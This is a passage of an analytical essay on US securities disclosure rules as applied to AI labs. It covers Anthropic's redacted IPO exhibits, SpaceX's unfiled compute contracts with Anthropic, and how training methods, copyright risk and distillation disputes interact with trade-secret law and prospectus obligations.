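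Investors can still challenge a redaction that the SEC staff never questioned. In the legend, the company states that the missing terms are not material. A court would probably treat that judgement as an opinion under *Omnicare*, which investors could challenge if the company had no reasonable basis for it. They could also make a simpler argument under Section 11, that the company left out a material term it was required to file.

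### When a company would still apply

Most companies now redact contracts without asking the SEC first, but some redactions still require an application. The redaction rules don't cover every document. The SEC gives the example of Schedule 13D, which investors file when they acquire more than 5% of a public company's voting shares and may want to influence it. Anyone who wants to redact part of a contract attached to a Schedule 13D has to apply. Cravath notes that a company also has to apply if it relies on a FOIA exemption other than the one for commercial information.

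A cautious company might apply even when it doesn't have to, because it would learn the staff's view before investors bought shares, and the order would give its directors some evidence that they had been careful. The order would not make it safe to hide a material term, since the staff don't allow that on either route. The company would also have to hand over the full contract, wait for an answer and accept an end date for the confidentiality. Few companies seem to think this worthwhile.

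Older orders expire. If the contract is still material when its order expires, the company can file it in full or apply for more time. If the SEC first issued the order more than three years ago, the company can instead refile the contract under the redaction rule, with no new justification unless the staff ask for one. Redactions made this way have no end date, even though the SEC originally allowed them only for a limited period. The staff expect many companies, perhaps most, to choose this option.

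### What Anthropic filed

Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October came with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026) examined them in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* on the day they appeared. Some exhibits are routine, such as the bylaws and the auditors' consents. Others set out financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, and arrangements that let the chief executive vote shares owned by two charities.

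Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements. Each redaction appears as "[***]", with a citation to Item 601(b)(10)(iv). The redacted terms include the prices per chip pod, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of computing capacity tied to Amazon's funding, and several conversion prices.

The largest financing document is an agreement with the chip supplier Broadcom, effective from 31 March 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes it a fee every quarter. Instead of paying in cash, Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reasonably describes this as a loan, though Anthropic never receives any money. Rijo quotes the agreement: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash."

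A note carries interest of 9% a year if Anthropic issues it in normal conditions, and 13% if Anthropic issues it during a "Breach Period", as defined in the contract. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years on a hypothetical $10 billion of notes, the debt would grow to 10 × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = $15.6 billion at 9%, and to $19.0 billion at 13%.

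Anyone can do that calculation because Anthropic left the total and both interest rates in the public copy. Investors would clearly want these terms, since they show how much the company may owe and how quickly the debt could grow. But investors can't work out from the exhibits how many chips the money will rent.

Anthropic filed the Broadcom note agreement as Exhibit 4.4, and the financing agreements with Amazon and Google are in the same series, which is for documents that define the rights of holders of the company's shares or debt. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) lets a company redact material contracts that it must file under paragraph (b)(10), but paragraph (b)(4), which governs the series Anthropic used, has no redaction provision. On a strict reading, Anthropic should have applied under Rule 406 before redacting anything in those agreements.

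Anthropic can reasonably answer that a $42 billion financing agreement is also a material contract, so paragraph (b)(10) would cover it whatever its exhibit number. The SEC let the registration take effect, but that doesn't settle the point. A court is unlikely to give the objection much weight, because the test for redaction would be nearly the same either way.

### The price of a chip pod

A pod is a large group of AI chips connected to work as one machine. The chips Anthropic uses include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Broadcom helps turn TPU designs into chips that a factory can make.

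Anthropic can argue that investors need to know the total cost but have little use for the unit price. They can see the $42 billion limit on the notes and the interest on them, and the accounts show what the company has been spending on computing. They also know roughly how much capacity is coming, because Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reported the planned size in gigawatts. Few investors could judge whether a pod's price was good without knowing its speed, power use and terms of service.

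Rivals such as OpenAI could use the price Anthropic pays Broadcom in their own negotiations. Broadcom has a separate programme to develop chips for OpenAI, as Tom's Hardware notes. Much of the damage from disclosure would fall on Broadcom, which would have to defend its price to other customers. That might have made the redaction harder for Anthropic to justify under the 2019 wording, which referred to harm to the company making the filing, but under the current wording it doesn't matter which company would be harmed.

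Computing power limits how many customers a lab can serve and how large a model it can train. If a pod costs 20% more than investors assume, the same budget rents about 17% fewer pods. An investor comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would want to know which gets more computing for its money, because a lasting difference would eventually affect their profits.

Anthropic's argument seems stronger. Broadcom's filing gave no amounts, so in the spring analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would receive $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. They were trying to work out the size of the business, which matters a great deal to shareholders of both companies. An investor who knows the total spending and the approximate capacity can manage without the price of each pod.

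### Google's revenue targets

Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Anthropic has redacted the targets. A reader of the exhibit therefore knows that some of the money depends on Anthropic's growth, but not how much the company must grow to receive it.

Anthropic could argue that the targets hardly matter to a company growing this fast. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters. Anthropic may already have passed targets that seemed ambitious when the two companies agreed on them. At a valuation of $2 trillion, $30 billion is 1.5% of the company, and the IPO has given Anthropic another source of cash. Publishing the targets might also mislead investors, who could mistake a negotiated figure for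 the company's own forecast.

One argument against the redaction is that Anthropic would lose access to Google's money just when its revenue had disappointed and other lenders would be warier too. Cape Fear Advisors estimated next year's revenue at about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continues, and at $193 billion or more on every growth rate it measured from the filing. If next year's target were $100 billion, to take an illustrative figure, Google would have to provide the money in the faster case and could refuse it in the slower one.

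The loss would be smaller than $30 billion, because Anthropic could borrow elsewhere at a higher interest rate. If the new rate were four percentage points higher, the gap between Broadcom's two interest rates, the extra interest would be 0.04 × $30 billion = $1.2 billion a year. A company with $82 billion of revenue could afford that. Anthropic would be in much more trouble if nobody would lend to it, because it has promised to spend enormous sums on computing regardless.

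*Basic* weighs an event's probability and its magnitude. Anthropic has published the magnitude, $30 billion, but withheld the revenue targets that investors would need to estimate the probability. This is the hardest of the three redactions to defend. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing the targets by telling investors whether its revenue already exceeds them. The exact figures are probably immaterial if revenue is comfortably above them, but if a target is still far off, investors have a strong claim to know that.

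### A conversion price

Some of Anthropic's financing lets the lender exchange its debt for shares. The conversion price is the amount of debt the lender gives up for each share, so a lower price means more new shares. Existing shareholders care about this because each new share reduces their percentage of the company.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the IPO price, and that any purchase would reduce what it has to provide under a separate financing facility. Once the price is public, readers can easily calculate how many shares $10 billion would buy. At $83 a share, Google would get about 120 million.

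Suppose a lender holds a $10 billion note with a secret conversion price. At $20 a share, the lender would receive 500 million shares, worth $41.5 billion at the IPO price. At $60, it would receive 167 million shares, worth $13.8 billion. The other shareholders would bear the $27.7 billion difference, which is about 1.4% of a company valued at $2 trillion.

Anthropic's best defence is that investors don't need the conversion price if the prospectus gives the number of shares that would exist after every conversion. Rijo also reports that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote until sold to an outsider, so a conversion into that class would not immediately weaken anyone's vote. And if the lender has already converted its notes, the old conversion price no longer matters.

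The 12% limit doesn't help much, because 12% of $2 trillion is $240 billion. The notes are also hard to value. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Both companies know the conversion price, so the price alone can't explain the gap, but an outsider who doesn't know it has little chance of working out whose figure is closer.

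Whether this redaction is lawful therefore depends on facts elsewhere in the filing. Anthropic can safely redact the conversion price of a note that no longer exists, or of one whose effect on the share count is already in the prospectus. If the note is large and the lender can still convert it, a buyer needs either the conversion price or a reliable maximum number of shares.

### Valuable to a rival, unimportant to an investor

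These examples show an awkwardness in the rule. A company redacts a term because it considers the term worth hiding, then states on the first page of the exhibit that the term doesn't matter to investors. The contradiction was plainer before the 2020 amendment, when a company's lawyers might have to argue in a single letter that publishing a price would damage the business and that shareholders would have no interest in it. The lawyers no longer have to argue that publication would do damage, though the company usually still believes it would.

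Securities lawyers generally reply that a term can matter to a rival without changing an investor's decision. The arithmetic often supports this. Suppose OpenAI learned what Anthropic pays for chips, and Anthropic ended up paying 2% more on its next $5 billion contract as a result. The extra $100 million would easily justify the legal cost of redacting the price. But it is only 0.005% of a $2 trillion valuation, too little to change a sensible investor's mind about the shares.

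On this reasoning, a larger company may redact more. A $100 million loss would be a fifth of the value of a start-up worth $500 million, so the start-up could hardly call the price immaterial. Anthropic can lawfully redact terms involving sums that a small AI company would have to publish, because the test is whether the information would matter to an investor's decision.

The reply is also weaker when a company redacts many terms. An investor may not need the price of a single type of pod, but a full set of prices from every supplier would show what it costs Anthropic to run its models. The rule applies the materiality test to "the omitted information", and the Supreme Court's test is based on the total mix of information available. Both suggest that a company should consider its redactions together as well as one by one.

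The reply is weakest for terms that rivals and investors would use in the same way. OpenAI could use a pod price in its own talks with Broadcom, while an ordinary shareholder could do very little with it. But both would use Google's revenue targets for Anthropic to judge how fast the company must grow to keep its funding. The value of such a term to a rival is a reason to suspect that it is material.

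## Contracts that are never filed

The redaction rule applies only to contracts that a company has to file. A company may not have to file even a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, because the duty to file under Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K depends on how ordinary the contract is for the business as well as on its size.

### The ordinary-course test

A company must file a material contract made outside the ordinary course of its business, such as an agreement to buy another company. Under Item 601(b)(10)(ii), a contract that "ordinarily accompanies the kind of business" the company runs is exempt unless it falls into one of four categories. Three of them cover contracts with insiders and certain shareholders, large purchases or sales of property and equipment, and important leases.

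The most important category for AI labs is contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent". The rule's examples include a continuing contract to sell the major part of the company's products or services, or to buy the major part of what it needs. A brewery must file its contract with a supermarket chain that buys most of its beer, but it can usually keep the contract private if the chain buys only a tenth.

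Not filing a contract hides more than redacting it, because a redacted exhibit usually still shows when each side can end the contract and what happens if a delivery is late. If the contract isn't filed, investors have only the company's description of it in the prospectus. The company doesn't have to list the contracts it left out or justify each missing term.

### What SpaceX told the SEC

Anthropic announced its computing deal with SpaceX on 6 May 2026. It said it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, but gave no price or end date. SpaceX disclosed both in its S-1 two weeks later. According to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either party can leave on 90 days' notice.

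On 28 May Elon Musk described the deal on X as "a 180 day lease" that could then be cancelled on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computing power back. The next day SEC staff wrote to SpaceX, noting the $1.25 billion a month it had disclosed in response to an earlier comment. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes the staff as asking "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement".

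SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) summarises their reply. They argued that SpaceX had made the agreements in the ordinary course of business and was not substantially dependent on them. If Anthropic left, they wrote, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They also called the 90-day exit "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

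SpaceX amended its prospectus the same day. Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, reports that in the new version either party could give notice only after an initial three months. The May version had left out this initial period. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant. If SpaceX had filed even a heavily redacted contract, investors could probably have found the initial period themselves.

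SpaceX went public on 12 June without filing the contracts. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) reports that the SEC released the letters on 13 July, so people who bought shares in the IPO could not first read SpaceX's reasons for leaving the contracts out.

### Was SpaceX substantially dependent on Anthropic?

SpaceX would probably succeed in arguing that its contract to rent out computing power was "ordinary", because renting computers to customers is what a data-centre business does. On the cover of its S-1, SpaceX also listed itself under the industry code for computer programming and data processing. However, SpaceX was new to doing so on this scale, and a company's first contract of a kind is hard to call ordinary.

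Whether SpaceX's business depended on the contract is harder to judge. The contract was worth about $15 billion a year, and SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors concludes from those figures that the business did depend on it. The comparison overstates the dependence a little, because Anthropic's payments would be added to the existing revenue. They would then make up 15 / (15 + 18.7) = 45% of the total, which is just short of "the major part" if that means more than half.

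SpaceX's resale argument is the stronger of its two, because it clearly had other buyers. Four days after the lawyers' letter, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 chips. Later in June, the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). The two deals total $1.07 billion a month, not far below what Anthropic was paying. Google's price is about $8,400 per chip per month, against about $3,800 for the roughly 325,000 chips in the Anthropic deal, though the chips may not be comparable.

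The exit argument is weaker, because a customer's freedom to leave makes the seller's revenue less secure without reducing the seller's need for it. SpaceX can fairly argue that a company desperate for the money would have insisted on a longer commitment. But if a short notice period were enough by itself, any company could keep its biggest contract off EDGAR by adding one, and investors would get less information about the revenue most likely to disappear.

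### The deal grows

In its October S-1, Anthropic disclosed that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX since May. The total was well above the $84.5 billion in the leaked draft.

| | SpaceX's final prospectus, June | Anthropic's S-1, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December |
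| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |
| End of the term | May 2029 | "Into 2029" |

At the full rate Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025.

Even with both descriptions, an outsider can't tell when the agreements end. Thirty months at $3.1 billion a month, from December 2026 to May 2029, come to $93 billion. The seven months before that could add between $8.75 billion, at the June rate, and $21.7 billion, at the full rate. The total is still at least $5.8 billion short of $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors infers that either the agreements now run past May 2029 or "up to" includes money Anthropic may never spend. Reading the contract would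 probably settle the question quickly.

SpaceX did not tell its shareholders the new terms. A public company must report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, including signing or materially amending an important contract. But the ordinary-course exemption applies to 8-Ks as well as exhibits, so a company that need not file a contract need not announce changes to it either. In July Cape Fear Advisors expected SpaceX to file an 8-K if the Anthropic deal changed materially. The deal then more than doubled. SpaceX had filed ten 8-Ks since its prospectus by the end of October, but the only agreement it reported under the heading for material agreements was its merger with Cursor, an AI coding company.

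Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but the company does not have to name the customer. SpaceX's quarterly reports show that "Customer B" provided 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or about $5.03 billion, in the third. On 29 October Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, notes that this put Anthropic ahead of the US government, long SpaceX's main source of income.

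Four days later Anthropic amended its S-1 and disclosed that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter. It did not name the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two figures but does not treat the match as proof. Bloomberg is very probably right, and the label "Customer B" hid little, since SpaceX had named Anthropic in its prospectus. The omission of the new terms mattered more. In August SpaceX told shareholders that customers could generally leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months", so shareholders could not tell whether that period was three months or eight.

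SpaceX will have to reconsider the exhibit question for its annual report. If Anthropic pays $9.3 billion a quarter, Google pays its full fee and SpaceX's other revenue stays at the third-quarter level, Anthropic will provide about 43% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX could still argue that this is less than the major part. But it would need more than three customers as big as Google to replace $3.1 billion a month, so it would be harder to claim that it could "easily" find other buyers.

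### Anthropic's own cloud contracts

Anthropic has left out large contracts too. The exhibits that Rijo lists include equity plans, severance terms, a credit agreement and two office leases, but no cloud contract with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX. An investor therefore could not read the terms on which Anthropic rents most of its computers.

The prospectus does describe the cloud contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments from the November amendment: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix. It can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

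SpaceX's argument about an easy exit would therefore not help Anthropic. Anthropic's natural defence is that a lab buys computing power as routinely as an airline buys fuel, and that it has many suppliers. It has committed a total of $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure. Google's minimum is 13.5% of that, Amazon's 12.3% and Microsoft's 5%, so none of them supplies anything like the major part. This is a fair reading of the rule, but it has the strange result that Anthropic can leave out a plainly material $110 billion contract partly because it has promised so much to other suppliers.

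Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, and the insider category includes contracts with "security holders named in the registration statement", which, read literally, would cover both companies. Anthropic could reply that the phrase means only the holders it must list in the share ownership section. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the lists of principal holders and related parties depend on voting shares, while Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. If that reading is right, giving its biggest suppliers non-voting shares has also made it easier for Anthropic to keep their contracts off EDGAR.

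Anthropic has a weaker case for leaving out its SpaceX agreements. It spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, just over half of it ($5.0 billion) on short-term computing. If nearly all of that short-term computing came from SpaceX, as the matching figures suggest, Anthropic was buying the major part of its computing, at least by cost, from one supplier. Anthropic could answer that short-term capacity costs much more than comparable long-term capacity, so SpaceX supplied a smaller share of its computing than of its spending. It also plans to replace short-term capacity as its own long-term supply arrives.

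The shortage of computing power that SpaceX's lawyers described makes this defence harder. It made SpaceX less dependent on Anthropic, which it could easily replace with another customer, but it also made Anthropic more dependent on SpaceX, because other suppliers are hard to find. SpaceX can also give notice from early 2027.

### Reading the other party's filings

A contract can be minor for one party and major for the other, so the smaller company often has to disclose what the larger one can leave out. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, which runs a global network of servers. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, whose contract makes up about 1.3% of Anthropic's total commitments. The contract's yearly value equals 39% of Akamai's revenue. Akamai named Anthropic in an 8-K and described the agreement as "no longer immaterial in amount or significance",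 wording that closely follows the exhibit rule.

Large suppliers tend to disclose less. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's parent, Alphabet, does not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings and refers only to "a private company". The minimum in Google's cloud contract averages about $16.5 billion a year, ten times the Akamai figure but only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Amazon is an exception, since it names Anthropic even though its contract is worth an even smaller share of its revenue. Of the 18 relationships in the comparison, eight appear by name only in Anthropic's prospectus and four only in the other company's filings.

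Comparing filings doesn't work when neither company has to disclose the deal. The cloud company CoreWeave has mentioned its work for Anthropic in press releases and an investor presentation, but neither company names the other in its 2026 filings. The method also depends on when each company files. SpaceX's shareholders could read the new terms in October because Anthropic, SpaceX's largest customer, happened to be going public. If Anthropic had postponed its IPO, as OpenAI did, those shareholders might still be relying on the terms from June.

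## Training methods as trade secrets

SEC staff can ask to see a contract that a company has redacted or left out. A lab's training methods are harder to specify because they exist in code, internal notes and researchers' memories, and no exhibit rule requires the lab to file them. Labs mostly protect these methods as trade secrets. This helps protect them from thieves and disloyal employees, but the lab must still tell investors what the securities rules require.

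### What the law protects

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue over it in federal court. Both use the three-part definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code (2021).

The first element, the type of information, covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, including methods and code. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, calls the definition "very broad". The second element requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, such as limiting access and having employees sign confidentiality agreements.

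Third, the information must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The law used to refer to "the public" here but now refers to people who could profit from the information, according to the comment on the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*. A lab therefore can't claim a training technique as a trade secret if every rival already uses it, even if the public has never heard of it.

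Proper means of learning a trade secret include independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that a divided Ninth Circuit panel ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told jurors that the accused company must prove it could have discovered the secrets lawfully. After that ruling, an owner will probably have to prove that the accused company could not have done so.

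| Information | Why it would probably qualify | Where the claim is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data mixture: how much code, web text and other material goes into training | A combination can be secret even if each source is public, and finding a good one takes expensive experiments | Labs use many of the same sources |
| Training recipe: the stages of training and the settings for each | It would save a rival many failed attempts | Researchers change jobs, and rivals may find the same recipe themselves |
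| Model weights | Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it | A lab that posts them for download gives up the secret |
| Evaluation sets: private questions for testing models | A rival could train on the questions and score well without being any better | A rival with good tests of its own may gain little |
| Compute efficiency: how to get the same model from less computing | It lets a lab charge less or train a better model for the same money | Rivals can guess at the size of the gain from prices and speed |

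Model weights are the clearest example of a trade secret, since a lab can restrict access to them and rivals can't rediscover them. The training delay that Anthropic accepted to protect its weights would be good evidence that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Knowledge of what fails can also qualify, because a lab that wasted $100 million on a training method that failed knows something that would save a rival the same expense.

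### Why publication ends protection

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that required pesticide makers to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they could sell a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. Congress amended the law in 1978 so that the EPA could publish much of the data and use it when reviewing rivals' applications.

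The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. It also said that if an owner tells a secret to people who have no duty to keep it, "his property right is extinguished".

Monsanto's claim to compensation depended on when it had submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, and Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee. It had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew by then that the EPA might publish them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell.

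A company planning an IPO is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. It knows the disclosure rules in advance and can raise money privately if it dislikes them, so it would struggle to argue that the SEC had taken its property by requiring a disclosure. A lab that printed its training recipe in a prospectus also could not make it secret again by amending the filing.

A patent requires its owner to publish how the invention works. In return, the owner can generally stop others from using it until 20 years after the application, even if they invented it independently. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it gives no rights against a rival who makes the same discovery on its own. Labs have a practical reason to prefer secrecy for training methods, because a patent owner would struggle to find out which methods a competitor uses inside its data centre.

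Much of what a company keeps confidential is not a trade secret. A contract can bar an employee from discussing a quarrel between the founders, even though a rival would learn nothing about building models from it. The difference hardly matters when a company redacts a contract, but it matters in court, because a company that sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act has to prove all three elements.

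### The exemption that Congress removed

Section 24(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 originally exempted public companies from revealing "trade secrets or processes" in filings under that Act, such as annual reports, and the SEC could not use the Act to make them do so. The Securities Act of 1933, which governs IPO prospectuses, had no general equivalent, though it let the SEC excuse a company from publishing part of a contract if publication would reduce the contract's value and investors did not need to see that part.

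Congress dropped the exemption when it rewrote Section 24 in 1975. The old text limited what the SEC could demand. The current version places the SEC's files under FOIA, whose exemptions limit only what outsiders can get from those files. Until 2020, the SEC's rule on describing the business contained a second exception, stating that the rule was not meant to make companies reveal nonpublic plans for new products if this would hurt their competitive position.

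A lab therefore has no general trade-secret exemption to cite when it objects to a disclosure. It seldom needs one, because the SEC asks very little about how a product works.

### What a prospectus must say about the technology

Item 101 of Regulation S-K requires a description of the business, including, where material, the progress of new products and the importance of patents and licences. The company must disclose its total spending on research and development under accounting rules. Item 105 covers risks, such as a rival stealing the company's secrets or the company infringing someone else's rights. Item 401(c) requires the company to identify significant employees who are not executives, and gives research scientists as an example.

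None of these rules requires a lab to disclose the size of a model, the data in it, the computing used to train it or its scores on internal tests. A lab can report many billions of dollars of research spending without saying how much it spent on any one model. It can also describe its legal risks in detail while keeping its engineering private. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, found SpaceX's S-1 to be one of the fullest accounts of the legal risks of running a frontier model.

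Dependence on key people is a harder subject for a lab than for most companies, because departing researchers take some of its methods with them. Four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that the prospectus didn't mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left in February and March. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group also pointed to a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group wanted to know whether SpaceX had considered writing down xAI's assets. SpaceX had bought xAI in February in a deal valuing it at $250 billion.

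SpaceX's risk factors acknowledged continuing "changes in personnel" in its AI business, so they did not present the departures as purely hypothetical, but they gave investors little idea of the scale. SpaceX could say that the departures were already public and that it also earns money from rockets and satellites. It could hardly have called the departures a trade secret, since its rivals already knew who had left.

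### A failed training run

Suppose a lab spends $600 million training its next main model, finds that it is no better than the old one and has to start again. This delays the release by three months. The lab had expected the new model to add $1.5 billion of revenue a month, so the delay costs it $4.5 billion, far more than the failed training run.

The lab can keep the reason for the failure secret, whether it was a bad data mixture or an unstable setting, because a rival could learn from it. It would probably have to disclose the delay, because Item 303 covers known events as well as trends, and a $4.5 billion loss of revenue would matter to most companies. The lab could write that it had restarted training and now expected to release the model about three months later than planned. It could not write only that development was "progressing well", because that would be a half-truth.

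A smaller failure may not need disclosure. In The Information's *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, Grace Kay reported on a chaotic year at xAI shortly before SpaceX's IPO. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, an employee had accidentally deleted important training data, and the company lost two to three weeks of work. Huxiu's fuller summary, *合计700亿美元：SpaceX正将算力基础转化为现金机器* (2026), adds that the data were for xAI's coding product.

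Losing two or three weeks on one product probably didn't matter much to investors in a company of SpaceX's size. Huxiu notes that SpaceX told investors it was training the next major Grok model but gave no release timetable, so the loss didn't contradict a promised date. A company that publishes no schedule has less to correct when something goes wrong, but it must still disclose a delay big enough to change its results.

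In the same report, one source told The Information that by mid-May the team responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five. If that was true, it probably mattered more to investors than the deleted data, because a lab can collect data again more easily than it can replace an experienced team.

### Training data that may infringe copyright

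A lab can usually keep its exact data mixture secret. If it copied some of the data illegally, though, it can't withhold the legal risk.

In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying without permission, but that its collection of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $75 billion for the same number of books. The liability came from how Anthropic had obtained the books, and a rival would have learned little about its training methods from that.

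Courts have not settled how far fair use protects AI training. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, 13 authors asked for permission to appeal a ruling in Meta's favour, arguing that judges had already reached different answers. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that the judge in the music publishers' case over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing. Under *Omnicare*, a lab can tell investors that it believes its training is lawful, but if it knows that it used pirated copies, it should also disclose that.

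A lab can disclose less if nobody has sued. Item 103 requires companies to describe material pending lawsuits and cases they know the government is considering. Accounting rules require a company to disclose a claim nobody has made yet only if someone will probably make it and the company has a reasonable chance of losing. Naming a pirated source in the prospectus would encourage the owners to sue, so the lab's lawyers will want to describe the risk without naming the source. That is probably acceptable if they also make clear that the problem exists and how much it might cost.

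Secrecy about sources may not last, because a copyright owner who sues can demand records of the training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing about Meta's training data. Meta had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used in training, and the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no more. Even if a court keeps such records from the public, any resulting damages will still appear in the company's accounts.

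### A model trained on a rival's outputs

Engineers can train one model on answers generated by another, a method called distillation. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch, and a company that does it has an obvious reason to keep it secret.

Six people involved in the work told The Information that xAI had long tried to use Anthropic's technology to develop its own products, and had continued after Anthropic cut off its access. According to Huxiu, xAI trained its coding models directly on Claude's answers for months. Huxiu also reports that after Anthropic withdrew access in January 2026, some engineers continued through personal accounts until Anthropic closed those too. Two people said xAI had also reached Claude through an intermediary, Blackbox AI, most recently in mid-May, days before SpaceX published its S-1.

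xAI's engineers also used Claude to help them write code. When that access ended, the co-founder Tony Wu told his team to expect "a hit on productivity", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. Using Claude as a programming assistant is a different thing from training on its answers, but Anthropic objected to both. Its commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products or train rival systems, as Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* explains.

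Anthropic would have a stronger claim for breach of contract than for theft of a trade secret. It sends Claude's answers to customers, so they are hardly secret, and copying them doesn't reveal the weights. xAI might call its method of choosing questions and filtering the answers a trade secret, but it couldn't use that claim to hide a serious risk that Anthropic would sue or that xAI would have to retrain a model without Claude's answers.

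The consequences for SpaceX were probably smaller than the story suggests. Musk had already admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said this was common in the industry, though Huxiu notes that neither he nor the company disclosed how much xAI had used Anthropic's. Despite the dispute, Anthropic became SpaceX's biggest computing customer four months after the cut-off. A court might well have found the practice immaterial to SpaceX as a whole. The risk would be much larger for a lab whose main product was a model that depended on a competitor's answers, and its prospectus would be misleading if it credited the model entirely to "our own research".

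### An efficiency gain that rivals could copy

If a lab found a way to train equally good models with 30% less computing, and the method was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, rivals could make the same reduction within weeks if the lab published it. No disclosure rule requires the lab to publish the method.

A secret training method will still affect the financial results in the prospectus. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on training, the method could save it $3 billion. The lab will have to explain a drop that large in its discussion of results, but "more efficient training" is a sufficient explanation. It should also warn investors if its advantage depends on a secret that others may discover.

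Hiding good news usually harms IPO buyers less than hiding bad news does, but it can harm people who sell, like the shareholders who sued in *Basic*. A lab that bought back its own shares while concealing a valuable discovery could therefore face a fraud claim from the sellers.

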